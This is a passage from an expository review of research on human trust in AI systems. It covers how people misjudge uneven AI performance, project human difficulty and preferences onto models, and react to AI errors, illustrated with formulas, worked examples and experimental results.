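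Evidence on AI agents is less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over two years, on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than a combined measure of reliability, which covers how consistently an agent performs, how well it handles small changes and how well its stated confidence matches its results. They say consistency and predictability need the most research.

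Their measure of consistency shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an agent's next attempt will succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at 90 tasks and always fails at the other 10 has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success at every task has the same accuracy, but its consistency is only 0.64. After one success, the first agent is certain to succeed at the same task again, while the second still has a 10% chance of failing.

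### What it costs not to know where the errors are

Better models may become safer for users who don't know where the errors are, even if the models remain just as uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has exact answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps. Users know the average quality of the answers but not where the gaps are.

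Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average span length at a random point on it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If engineers double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the bridge. Similarly, in Gans's model, a larger AI has smaller errors, but their relative unevenness does not change.

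The loss from not seeing the gaps does change. Let R be the average error that a user can tolerate divided by the AI's actual average error. A perfect answer is worth 1 to her, and doing without the AI is worth 0. A blind user who relies on the AI for everything gains 1 − 1/R per task. A fully informed user skips the tasks on which the expected error is too large. Gans's formulas give these values:

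| R | Blind user | Informed user | Loss from being blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.752 | 0.002 |

The AI's average error halves with each row, while the kind of work stays the same. Knowing where the errors are helps a great deal when the AI is barely good enough, and hardly at all when it is much better than it needs to be. But if a user gives a better AI more delicate work, her tolerance for error falls, R falls with it, and knowing where the errors are becomes useful again.

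A user can also be wrong about the average itself. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a worker who divides a fixed number of hours between projects. Each project needs some set-up time, t₀. The AI attempts the work, and the worker then spends time t checking and correcting it. If the AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−k), the project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−k−t). With C hours in total, the expected number of successful projects is

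(1 − e^(−k−t)) × C / (t + t₀)

The worker chooses t to maximise this number, but uses her own estimate of k. If she overestimates the AI, she checks too little and takes on too many projects. The following figures apply the formula to 100 hours, a one-hour set-up time and a worker who always believes k is twice its true value.

| AI's true success rate | Rate the worker believes | Hours of checking per project | Successful projects | Successful projects with accurate beliefs |
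|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 0% | 1.15 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 22% | 39% | 0.36 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 29.3 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 22% to 29%, the worker stops checking altogether and completes fewer projects than she would without AI. This fall in output as the AI improves is the scaling paradox. If the AI improves further, her output rises again because she has no checking left to cut, and it exceeds her output without AI once the success rate passes about 32%. Qi and Wang derive the paradox mathematically and do not test it on real workers. It also requires the worker to keep greatly overestimating the AI as it improves. Qi and Wang argue that such errors can last because models change quickly and vary between tasks, and because people often do not find out whether advice they ignored was right.

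Underestimating the AI does less harm than overestimating it. The worker checks more than she needs to and finishes fewer projects than she could, but a better AI never reduces her output. The beliefs calculated for GPT-4 put its expected accuracy at 63%, while its true accuracy was 76%. If those beliefs were typical, its users were underestimating it.

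## Mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot: judging AI by what people find hard

When people think less of an AI system for missing an easy question, the question is usually one that people find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, the assumption that tasks people find hard or similar to each other are also hard or similar for an AI system. They studied it in two laboratory experiments with school mathematics and a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice.

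### Easy failures and hard successes

Human projection combines two ideas, one of which is the ability model that people use to judge each other. Like item response theory, it gives an agent a single ability and each problem a single difficulty. Failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. The opposite results are weak evidence, because almost anyone can solve an easy problem and many able people fail hard ones.

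The other idea is projection itself. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person thinks a problem has for an AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They derive λ from how little the person knows. If she has only a vague impression of what is hard for an AI, she leans on what she knows about people, and λ is close to 1.

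In an invented example, a person thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. She believes that a strong agent solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and that a weak agent solves 70% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones. If the agent fails an easy problem, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is strong at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 14%. But the agent is an AI whose errors don't depend on how hard people find a problem. It solves 80% of all problems if it is strong and 50% if it is weak. The last column shows what she should expect of it.

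| What she sees | Chance she gives to a strong agent | Success she expects on a hard problem | Success she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% | 65% |
| A failure on an easy problem | 14% | 21% | 59% |
| A failure on a hard problem | 32% | 29% | 59% |
| A success on an easy problem | 58% | 41% | 68% |
| A success on a hard problem | 80% | 51% | 68% |

People underestimate the AI on hard problems, whatever they have seen it do. The difficulty of the problem they watched it attempt changes their forecast by 8 to 10 percentage points, though it should have no effect. On easy problems they overestimate the AI. Before seeing it attempt anything, they expect it to solve about 83%, but it solves 65%.

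### What people expected of ChatGPT

For their experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. These adults solved 67% of the problems on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%, but it got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody solved.

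In the belief study, 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. The instructions didn't mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

Participants' expectations were nearly right on average, at 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for people. For each additional point of human difficulty, their expectations fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for people. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. But their trust in ChatGPT had almost no resolution. When a participant's expectation was 10 points higher for one problem than for another, ChatGPT's success rate was only about 0.6 points higher, compared with 5.8 points for human test-takers.

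The slope for ChatGPT was half the slope for people, which might suggest that participants projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only half as strongly as onto other people. Dreyfuss and Raux tested another explanation, that participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Someone who expects an agent to solve nearly every problem has little room to lower her expectations as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

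How wrong the participants were depended on the chatbot. ChatGPT's success rate fell by about 0.1 points per point of human difficulty, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.1 for the slope. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to Google's Bard, which solved about 65% of them. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 points per point of difficulty, so participants would have been right if they had expected the same slope for Bard that they expected for ChatGPT. GPT-4 solved about 95% of the problems, which left few errors to predict.

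The researchers then tested the ability model directly. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT or a person had solved one of the hardest problems. They then saw whether the same agent had solved a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and estimated again. After a success, estimates for ChatGPT rose by 1.6 points more for every 10 points of difficulty in the problem it had solved. After a failure, they fell by 0.8 points less for every 10 points of difficulty in the problem it had missed. Both results fit the ability model. Estimates for people followed the same pattern, with somewhat larger effects.

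The results for failures are better evidence for the ability model, although the effect is smaller. Participants were predicting performance on a hard problem, so a hard success could raise their expectations more than an easy one simply because it was more similar to that problem. By the same reasoning, a hard failure should have lowered expectations more than an easy failure. It lowered them less, which the ability model can explain but similarity cannot.

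### Why projection leads to using AI for everything or nothing

A person who rates an AI's ability with a single number will tend to think it is either better than people at every task or worse at every task. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this result for a firm that must assign each of two types of task, one easy and one hard, to people or to an AI. The firm knows how able people are and learns about the AI's ability only from the tasks the firm assigns to it.

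In the delegation study, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best choice was to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. The following figures come from applying the item response formula from the trivia experiment to someone who projects fully (λ = 1), with people's ability set at 0.

| Where she sees the AI's work | Ability she infers | Success she expects on easy problems | Success she expects on hard problems | What she does next |
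|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 1.87 | 96% | 66% | Uses the AI for both |
| Easy problems only | −0.60 | 66% | 14% | Uses the AI for neither |
| Both | 0.90 | 90% | 42% | Keeps the AI for both |

The AI scores 66% on both hard and easy problems, while people score 23% on the hard ones and 78% on the easy ones. If a user begins with hard problems, she concludes that the AI must be nearly perfect on easy ones. Beginning with easy problems leads her to conclude that it would be hopeless on hard ones, so she stops using it and sees nothing that could change her mind.

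Dreyfuss and Raux prove the general result using Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept for people who learn with a wrong model of the world. A choice is an equilibrium if a person who interprets the resulting evidence using her own model keeps making that choice. Not using the AI at all is always an equilibrium, using it for both types of task is one if its combined record is good enough, and using it for only one type never is. In an extension where the AI improves over time, projection first delays adoption and then leads to too much of it.

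The argument assumes a person who never stops believing that problems easy for people are also easy for the AI. After she has given the AI both types of problem, she expects it to solve 90% of the easy ones but keeps seeing it solve 66%. Because she projects fully, she can only pick the ability that fits the results best overall. A real person might notice the gap and give up the belief.

### Morgan and the black box

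Most participants in the delegation study gave up the assumption that problems hard for people are also hard for AI, or never held it strongly. They saw 60 problems, 30 easy and 30 hard, in random order. For each one, they chose a person or the AI to solve it, saw whether their choice had succeeded, and earned a small bonus if it had. They then made one final choice, with more money at stake, about who would solve ten more problems of each type.

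Dreyfuss and Raux varied how they presented the AI. One group of 59 people worked with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group, of 58, worked with a "black box" that had none of these features. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for both types of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. More of the black-box group made the best choice (73%, compared with 55% of the Morgan group).

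Choosing the AI for everything was a small mistake here. On average, the best choice would give 14.4 right answers out of 20, the AI alone 13.2, and people alone 10.1. A presentation that made participants reject the AI altogether would have done more harm than one that made them use it too much.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that presentation had an effect than it does for the explanation of that effect. By the end of the 60 problems, the Morgan group expected the AI to solve 71% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, so on average they no longer thought that problems people find hard were harder for the AI. They expected people to solve 72% of the easy problems, about the same as the AI. The black-box group expected the AI to solve 61% of the easy problems and people to solve 69%. The plain presentation may have worked mainly by making participants expect less of the AI, which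 happened to favour the right choice.

When Dreyfuss and Raux tested this possibility by controlling for participants' expectations at the start, the effect on full adoption barely changed. Participants' expectations at the end, when they chose, could still have had an effect. An earlier sample of 309 people provides better support for projection. In the Morgan group, those who expected more of the AI on easy problems also expected more of it on hard ones, and this link was much weaker in the black-box group. General optimism about AI could also produce such a link, as in the trivia experiment, but it is less clear why a name and a logo would strengthen the link.

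In that earlier sample, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not make the best choice more common. Some participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and recruited the second sample. The improvement from 55% to 73% comes from this second sample of 117 people and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

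### Useless answers about parenting

People also judge an AI's errors by how understandable the same errors would be in a person. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and shows the answer to it. Staff have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question.

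In one real exchange, a user asked which car seat to buy. Answers about where in the car to install the seat or which brand of baby food is best would be equally useless, but a person might make the first mistake, and the second would be much stranger. The researchers searched about 2,200 conversations for similar pairs of useless answers, given to two users who had asked the same thing. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. The final five pairs had equal median usefulness ratings but very different median reasonableness ratings.

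The main experiment had 905 participants who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. All of them read the same three useful answers, then two useless ones, which were reasonable errors for some participants and unreasonable errors for others. The unreasonable errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable errors did, and their trust ratings by 75% more. At the end, participants could take a link to either the chatbot or a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. In the following three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, or about 15 people and 6 people.

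This is good evidence that strange errors reduce trust in an AI more than other errors do, and also reduce its use somewhat. It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd error is not a sign of low accuracy in Dewey, because Dewey always shows the answer that its similarity measure ranks highest, and most of its answers are very useful. But participants did not know how good the measure was. A cruder chatbot would presumably give more answers about baby food to people who asked about car seats, so one such answer is some evidence that the chatbot is crude. The experiment did not compare chatbots of different quality, so it cannot show how strong that evidence is. Strange answers do have one advantage for users, who can see at once that the chatbot has misunderstood them.

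### Projecting preferences

Besides difficulty and similarity, people also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to predict that the AI would choose what they had chosen themselves.

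He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

ρ × her own choice + (1 − ρ) × the average human choice + r × the AI's bias

where the bias is the difference between the AI's choice and the average human choice. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. As an invented example, take a person who would invest $20 out of $100, in a population that invests $50 on average, with an AI that would invest $80. If both ρ and r are 0.5, she expects it to invest 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = $50. She may let it invest for her and find that it takes far more risk than she expected.

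In their model, making an AI's choices more like people's can leave users worse off, because those who underestimate its remaining bias may delegate decisions they should have kept. People with unusual preferences may do better, since they are less likely to delegate by mistake. He and colleagues found no evidence that participants with more experience of AI projected their own choices onto GPT-4o less or predicted its choices better. If people project difficulty in a similar way, practice with chatbots may not stop them, although the Morgan group's beliefs did change after they saw results on the same kinds of problem.

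### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

In another experiment, people were not significantly less willing to pay for an AI tool when it made errors on easy tasks than when it made them on hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for success.

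More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Its confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 3 cents, so the extra drop in bids from errors on easy diagrams could be zero or as large as the drop from two more errors.

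Bids were also an insensitive measure of belief. A risk-neutral person who expected the AI to keep making errors at the demonstrated rate would have bid $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents, perhaps because success also depended on the participant's own prompt. Bids changed so little with the error rate that a modest effect of difficulty would be hard to detect. In a questionnaire about how useful AI is to them, however, participants lowered their ratings more after errors on easy problems than after errors on hard ones.

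An average bid can also hide what people have learned. If a tool fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones, a participant who notices this should bid little for simple diagrams and a lot for complex ones. Someone who has seen the usual pattern should do the reverse. Their average bids could be the same, even though neither treats the tool's errors as a sign of one general ability. The pattern was easy to notice because participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. In the belief study, Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one result, which leaves more room for assumptions about what is hard.

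Anthis and colleagues suggest a distinction that fits these results, between whether an AI's performance matches what users expect (alignment) and whether users are confident about what it can and cannot do (clarity). A calculator is very unlike a person, yet people know what it is good for. Alignment helps people reach clarity from a few examples, but experience or an obvious pattern can also produce it. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy problems were unexpected but clear. In the parenting experiment, a reader who saw one answer about baby food could not tell which questions the chatbot would get wrong next.

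In an exploratory analysis, easy errors did reduce bids more than hard ones among people who had seen five errors and who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Those people bid about 9 cents less than people who had seen the same errors but often read or watch such material. People who follow AI may already expect it to fail at simple things.

### Human time and AI success

Whether projection is a mistake depends on how well human difficulty predicts an AI's errors. On software tasks, it now predicts them well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks that took them from a second to many hours, then gave the same tasks to models released since 2019. The logarithm of the human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success.

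They summarise each model by its 50% time horizon, h, the human time of tasks that it completes half the time. For a task that takes people time t, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

The formula again uses ability minus difficulty, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. In effect, the method assumes full human projection, and it fits the data well. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures imply that β is close to 1, which simplifies the formula to p = h / (h + t). The model would complete about 94% of four-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

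The fit is good partly because the tasks vary so much. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking out a file name from writing specialised code for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, and that models do worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. It also matters whose times are used. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched the contractors' times, so a maintainer who judged a job by her own speed would have expected too much of the AI.

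*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, this time estimating each task's difficulty partly from which systems completed it. How long a task takes people was a strong predictor of its difficulty overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes it made almost no difference. Someone who had seen an AI do a three-minute task therefore had nearly as much reason to trust it with a 30-minute task as with another three-minute one. The same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours made tasks much harder for the AI systems.

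The reanalysis also shows that the time a task takes people only partly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. If only a system's general ability and a task's length mattered, repeated attempts by the same system at the same task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Systems tend to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others of the same length. A user who has seen an AI do a particular job has therefore learned something she could not have worked out from how long the job takes people.

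Outside software, the evidence for projection is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian report that other researchers found only a weak relation between how long a task takes people and how well AI does on it, both for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as exceptions to the rule that tasks people can do quickly are easy for AI. On the South Korean exam questions, students' error rates explained at most 27% of the variation in models' accuracy.

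The newest models fail so few tasks on existing tests that uneven performance is harder to find. METR (2026) reported in January that even its expanded task set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. For school mathematics like the TIMSS problems, the main risk of projection today is underuse. A person who still expects an AI to solve only 65% of the hardest problems will do or check work that she could safely leave to it.

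### What one easy failure is worth now

How hard people find a task can be a good guide to an AI's average performance and still mislead people who see the AI fail at something easy. Suppose a user has one of two assistants, with time horizons of 15 minutes and 4 hours, but doesn't know which. By the simplified formula, the weaker assistant fails 6.3% of one-minute tasks and the stronger one 0.4%. The weaker assistant is 15 times as likely to fail such a task, so if the user first thought the two equally likely, one failure should make her 94% sure that she has the weaker one.

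Some failures have nothing to do with a task's length. An early version of ChatGPT, for example, could not count the letters "r" in "strawberry". If both assistants always fail at 5% of tasks for such reasons, the weaker one fails 10.9% of one-minute tasks and the stronger one 5.4%. The same failure is then only twice as likely from the weaker assistant, so she should be 67% sure that she has the weaker one.

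Success at a hard task remains informative even when an AI makes silly mistakes. The stronger assistant is 11 times as likely as the weaker one to complete an eight-hour task, and that ratio stays the same when both fail at an additional 5% of tasks. Projection is therefore most misleading when people write off an AI after a silly mistake, and much less so when they are impressed by a difficult success. In Dreyfuss and Raux's belief study, difficulty affected people's judgments of ChatGPT about half as much after failures as after successes. But even a small effect was too large, because ChatGPT's errors had so little to do with what people find hard.

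## When errors on some inputs change trust in the others

People can check an AI system's work only on inputs they understand. The caseworker who reads English but not Somali can compare the summaries of English letters with the originals, and must then decide how far to trust the summaries of Somali letters. Several experiments have put people in her position by mixing inputs they could and could not judge, or by making a system unreliable on only one kind of input.

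### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people classify pictures with a simulated AI. Half of them saw animals and half saw geometric shapes. Each person saw 30 pictures, 15 familiar (a cat, a rectangle) and 15 unfamiliar. The unfamiliar animals were species such as the markhor and the kakapo. The researchers invented the unfamiliar shapes and their names, such as "Scleratice", so nobody could know the right answer. The AI named each picture, and participants said whether they thought the name was correct but never found out whether it was.

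The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants could notice the change only on familiar pictures, where they knew whether the AI had made a mistake 99.7% of the time for shapes and 90.4% of the time for animals. Each unfamiliar picture came right after a familiar one, so the researchers could test whether a visible mistake affected how often participants agreed with the AI on the next picture.

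People were more likely to agree with the AI about an unfamiliar shape if it had just named a familiar one correctly. The odds of agreeing were 1.62 times as high as after a mistake, so someone who agreed half the time after a mistake would agree about 62% of the time after a correct answer. For animals, the ratio was 1.56. The paper's regression coefficient for animals implies a larger ratio, 1.78, so the published figures are not quite consistent, but they all show more agreement after a correct answer.

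Pareek and colleagues analysed agreement by the AI's previous answer, not by phase. Most of the visible mistakes came in the middle ten pictures, so the odds ratios combine a reaction to the last answer with any general loss of trust during that phase. Participants' comments mention both. Their trust ratings, on a seven-point scale, do show the change by phase. Average trust fell from 3.94 after the first ten pictures to 3.20 after the next ten for shapes, and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals, which is a small drop given that the AI's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points.

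Using their rule of thumb, participants correctly judged whether the AI was right about an unfamiliar picture 49.8% of the time for shapes and 49.2% for animals, no better than chance. If the AI's accuracy changed in the same way on unfamiliar pictures as it did overall, always agreeing with it would have been right 60% of the time, and agreeing in the good phases but disagreeing in the bad one would have been right 80% of the time. Participants adjusted their trust in the right direction after the AI made a mistake, but probably doubted it too often when it was doing well.

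A single message affected trust about as much as ten pictures that the AI mostly got wrong. Before the last phase, some participants read that the AI's model had just been updated. Their final trust was about 0.7 points higher than that of people who read no message, although the AI performed identically for both groups. An apology also raised trust, but a message denying the AI's mistakes did not.

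### When familiar inputs are a good guide

Users can learn about an AI's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from its accuracy on familiar ones only if the two are correlated. A dirty camera lens or a faulty software update would make an AI worse at recognising both cats and kakapos, so a mistake about a cat would be a reason to trust it less on kakapos. A shortage of kakapo pictures in the training data would reduce its accuracy only on kakapos, so users could not detect the problem from its performance on cats.

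As an invented example, a walker has one of two apps for identifying animals and thinks each equally likely. App A is right about 98% of common animals and app B about 80%. If the app makes a mistake on a common animal, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is app A at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. What she should then expect on rare animals depends on how good each app is with them:

| Accuracy on rare animals | Expected accuracy before the mistake | Expected accuracy after the mistake |
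|---|---|---|
| App A 90%, app B 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Both apps 70% | 70% | 70% |
| App A 50%, app B 90% | 70% | 86% |

The last row could occur if app B's developers trained it mainly on rare wildlife. A walker who always trusts an app less after it makes a mistake is right only in the first case.

Even then, her level of trust may be wrong. In the first row, app B is correct on 80% of common animals and 50% of rare ones. If she learned its accuracy on common animals and expected the same on rare ones, her estimate for rare ones would be 30 percentage points too high.

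Pareek and colleagues suggest letting people work with an AI on familiar inputs where its accuracy is representative of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. That could work well, but someone has to measure both accuracies before choosing the examples. A developer who has both figures could also publish them. Pareek and colleagues leave open which approach would calibrate trust better.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

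Participants in the picture experiment knew what a rectangle looks like. In many other situations, people can only compare the AI's answer with their own opinion and can't find out which is right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people in these situations treat an AI's agreement with them as a sign that it is accurate.

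Their participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They made an initial prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. People in a pilot study had been confident about the first 20 cases. Each participant saw predictions from one of three simulated models, which agreed with the majority of the pilot group on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were right on exactly 70% of them. People felt unsure about the last ten cases, on which the models made identical predictions.

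Among the 301 participants, the more often the model had agreed with someone, the more that person followed it on the cases they were unsure about. Between the lowest and highest levels of agreement, the agreement fraction differed by about a third of a standard deviation and the switch fraction by about half a standard deviation. Participants whose model had agreed with them more also thought it was more accurate, and they followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

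How well agreement works as a substitute for feedback depends on how often the person herself is right. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that she is right with probability h and the model with probability m, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

| Her accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 60% accurate model |
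|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a participant is always right, how often she agrees with a model equals the model's accuracy. Participants were nearly always right about the familiar shapes, but in the speed-dating experiment the majority view was right on only 14 of the 20 confident cases. A participant who was right that often would agree with the better model on about 13 of 20 cases and with the worse one on about 11, which is too small a difference to notice reliably.

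Errors are also often correlated. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

People largely stopped using this rule of thumb when they were told the model's overall accuracy. In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers told participants after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then relied more on the model if its accuracy was 80%, and their level of agreement with it no longer had a significant effect on average. In the 80% group, people who had often agreed with the model seemed to rely on it slightly less than those who had agreed less often, though this difference was not statistically significant.

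The effect might be real, because once people know a model's accuracy, how often they disagree with it is evidence about their own ability. If a model is right on 80% of cases and a person disagrees with it on half of them, she can have been right on at most 70%. If she disagrees with it on only a fifth, she could have been right every time. Someone who learns that she is poor at the task should use the model more.

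How much people rely on a model also depends on how confident they were when they disagreed with it. In a third experiment, Lu and Yin compared models that agreed with participants about equally often, but on cases where participants had different levels of confidence. Participants relied less on a model after confidently disagreeing with it if they had also been confident when they agreed with it. If they had been unsure when they agreed, confident disagreements made no significant difference.

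### Confident mistakes on one type of question

An AI system can also show users a confidence level for each answer. If these levels are reliable, people can rely on the high-confidence answers and check the rest. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game with 60 questions to study what happens when the confidence levels are unreliable.

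The researchers made up questions that had no real answer, so participants could not look anything up. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. They then learned the result and gained or lost the money.

On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Answers with more than 55% confidence were therefore always right, and those with less than 45% were always wrong. Someone who learned this pattern could correctly judge about 91% of answers as right or wrong, and participants who saw only normal questions judged 92% correctly.

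After the first ten questions, other participants saw a run of confident mistakes, in which the AI was wrong but stated a confidence of 70% to 100%. The questions then returned to normal. The table gives averages for different numbers of confident mistakes. Each group had 27 to 39 people.

| Confident mistakes | Bet soon afterwards (up to question 40) | Bet after question 40 | Correct judgments soon afterwards | Correct judgments after question 40 |
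|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five confident mistakes, people's bets had still not recovered when the game ended 45 normal questions later. People got better at judging the answers again, but they kept betting less on their judgments. From the 19th question onwards, they earned $1.58 on average, compared with $2.07 for people who saw no confident mistakes. Confident mistakes did more harm than correct answers given with low confidence.

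The strong reaction is understandable, since participants had just learned a rule with no exceptions and then watched it fail. The slow recovery is harder to justify, because the share of misleading answers they had seen fell from a third (5 of 15) just after the confident mistakes to one in twelve by the end. But the whole game took less than seven minutes on average, and the 45 normal questions after the mistakes took only about five minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether trust would have returned after a day or a week.

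To test carryover, Dhuliawala and colleagues gave another 62 people a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, each labeled by type. Half of the people saw confident mistakes only in trivia, and the other half saw them only in mathematics. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents, a little more than half as much, on the other type.

Some carryover was reasonable here, since a fault in how a system estimates its confidence in mathematics could also affect its confidence estimates on trivia. But Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this inference can be wrong when a product sends different questions to different specialised models without users seeing it.

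The bets may also exaggerate the carryover of trust. Participants bet on their own judgment, so a person who was certain that the AI was wrong would bet the full 10 cents. A lower bet means that she is less sure she can tell right answers from wrong ones, or that she is being more careful with money. Confident mistakes cost participants up to 10 cents each, and people who have just lost money may bet less on everything. Comparing them with a group that lost the same amount for a reason unrelated to the AI would show how much of the drop in bets came from caution.

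### Choice independence

Some researchers regard any such spread as a failure of rationality. Their standard comes from expected utility theory, the account of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. One of its axioms, independence, says that if a person prefers gamble X to gamble Y, then for any third gamble Z and any probability p above zero, she should also prefer

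pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z

where pX + (1 − p)Z means getting X with probability p and Z otherwise. For example, an AI's prediction has a 90% chance of winning a dollar and her own has a 70% chance. A coin toss then decides whether she gets the result of the prediction or of some other gamble worth z dollars on average. Using the AI is worth 0.45 + 0.5z and using her own prediction is worth 0.35 + 0.5z. The AI is better by 10 cents, whatever z is.

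*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) applies choice independence to delegation. Under this principle, a person who would hand task A to an AI that is good at both A and an unrelated task B should still do so when the AI is good at A but bad at B.

The 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. For one crop, they received a simple rule that made their own predictions fairly accurate. The other crop was much harder to predict, and they had to work out a rule from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. For some participants, the AI gave the best possible predictions for both crops, while for others it made systematic errors on one.

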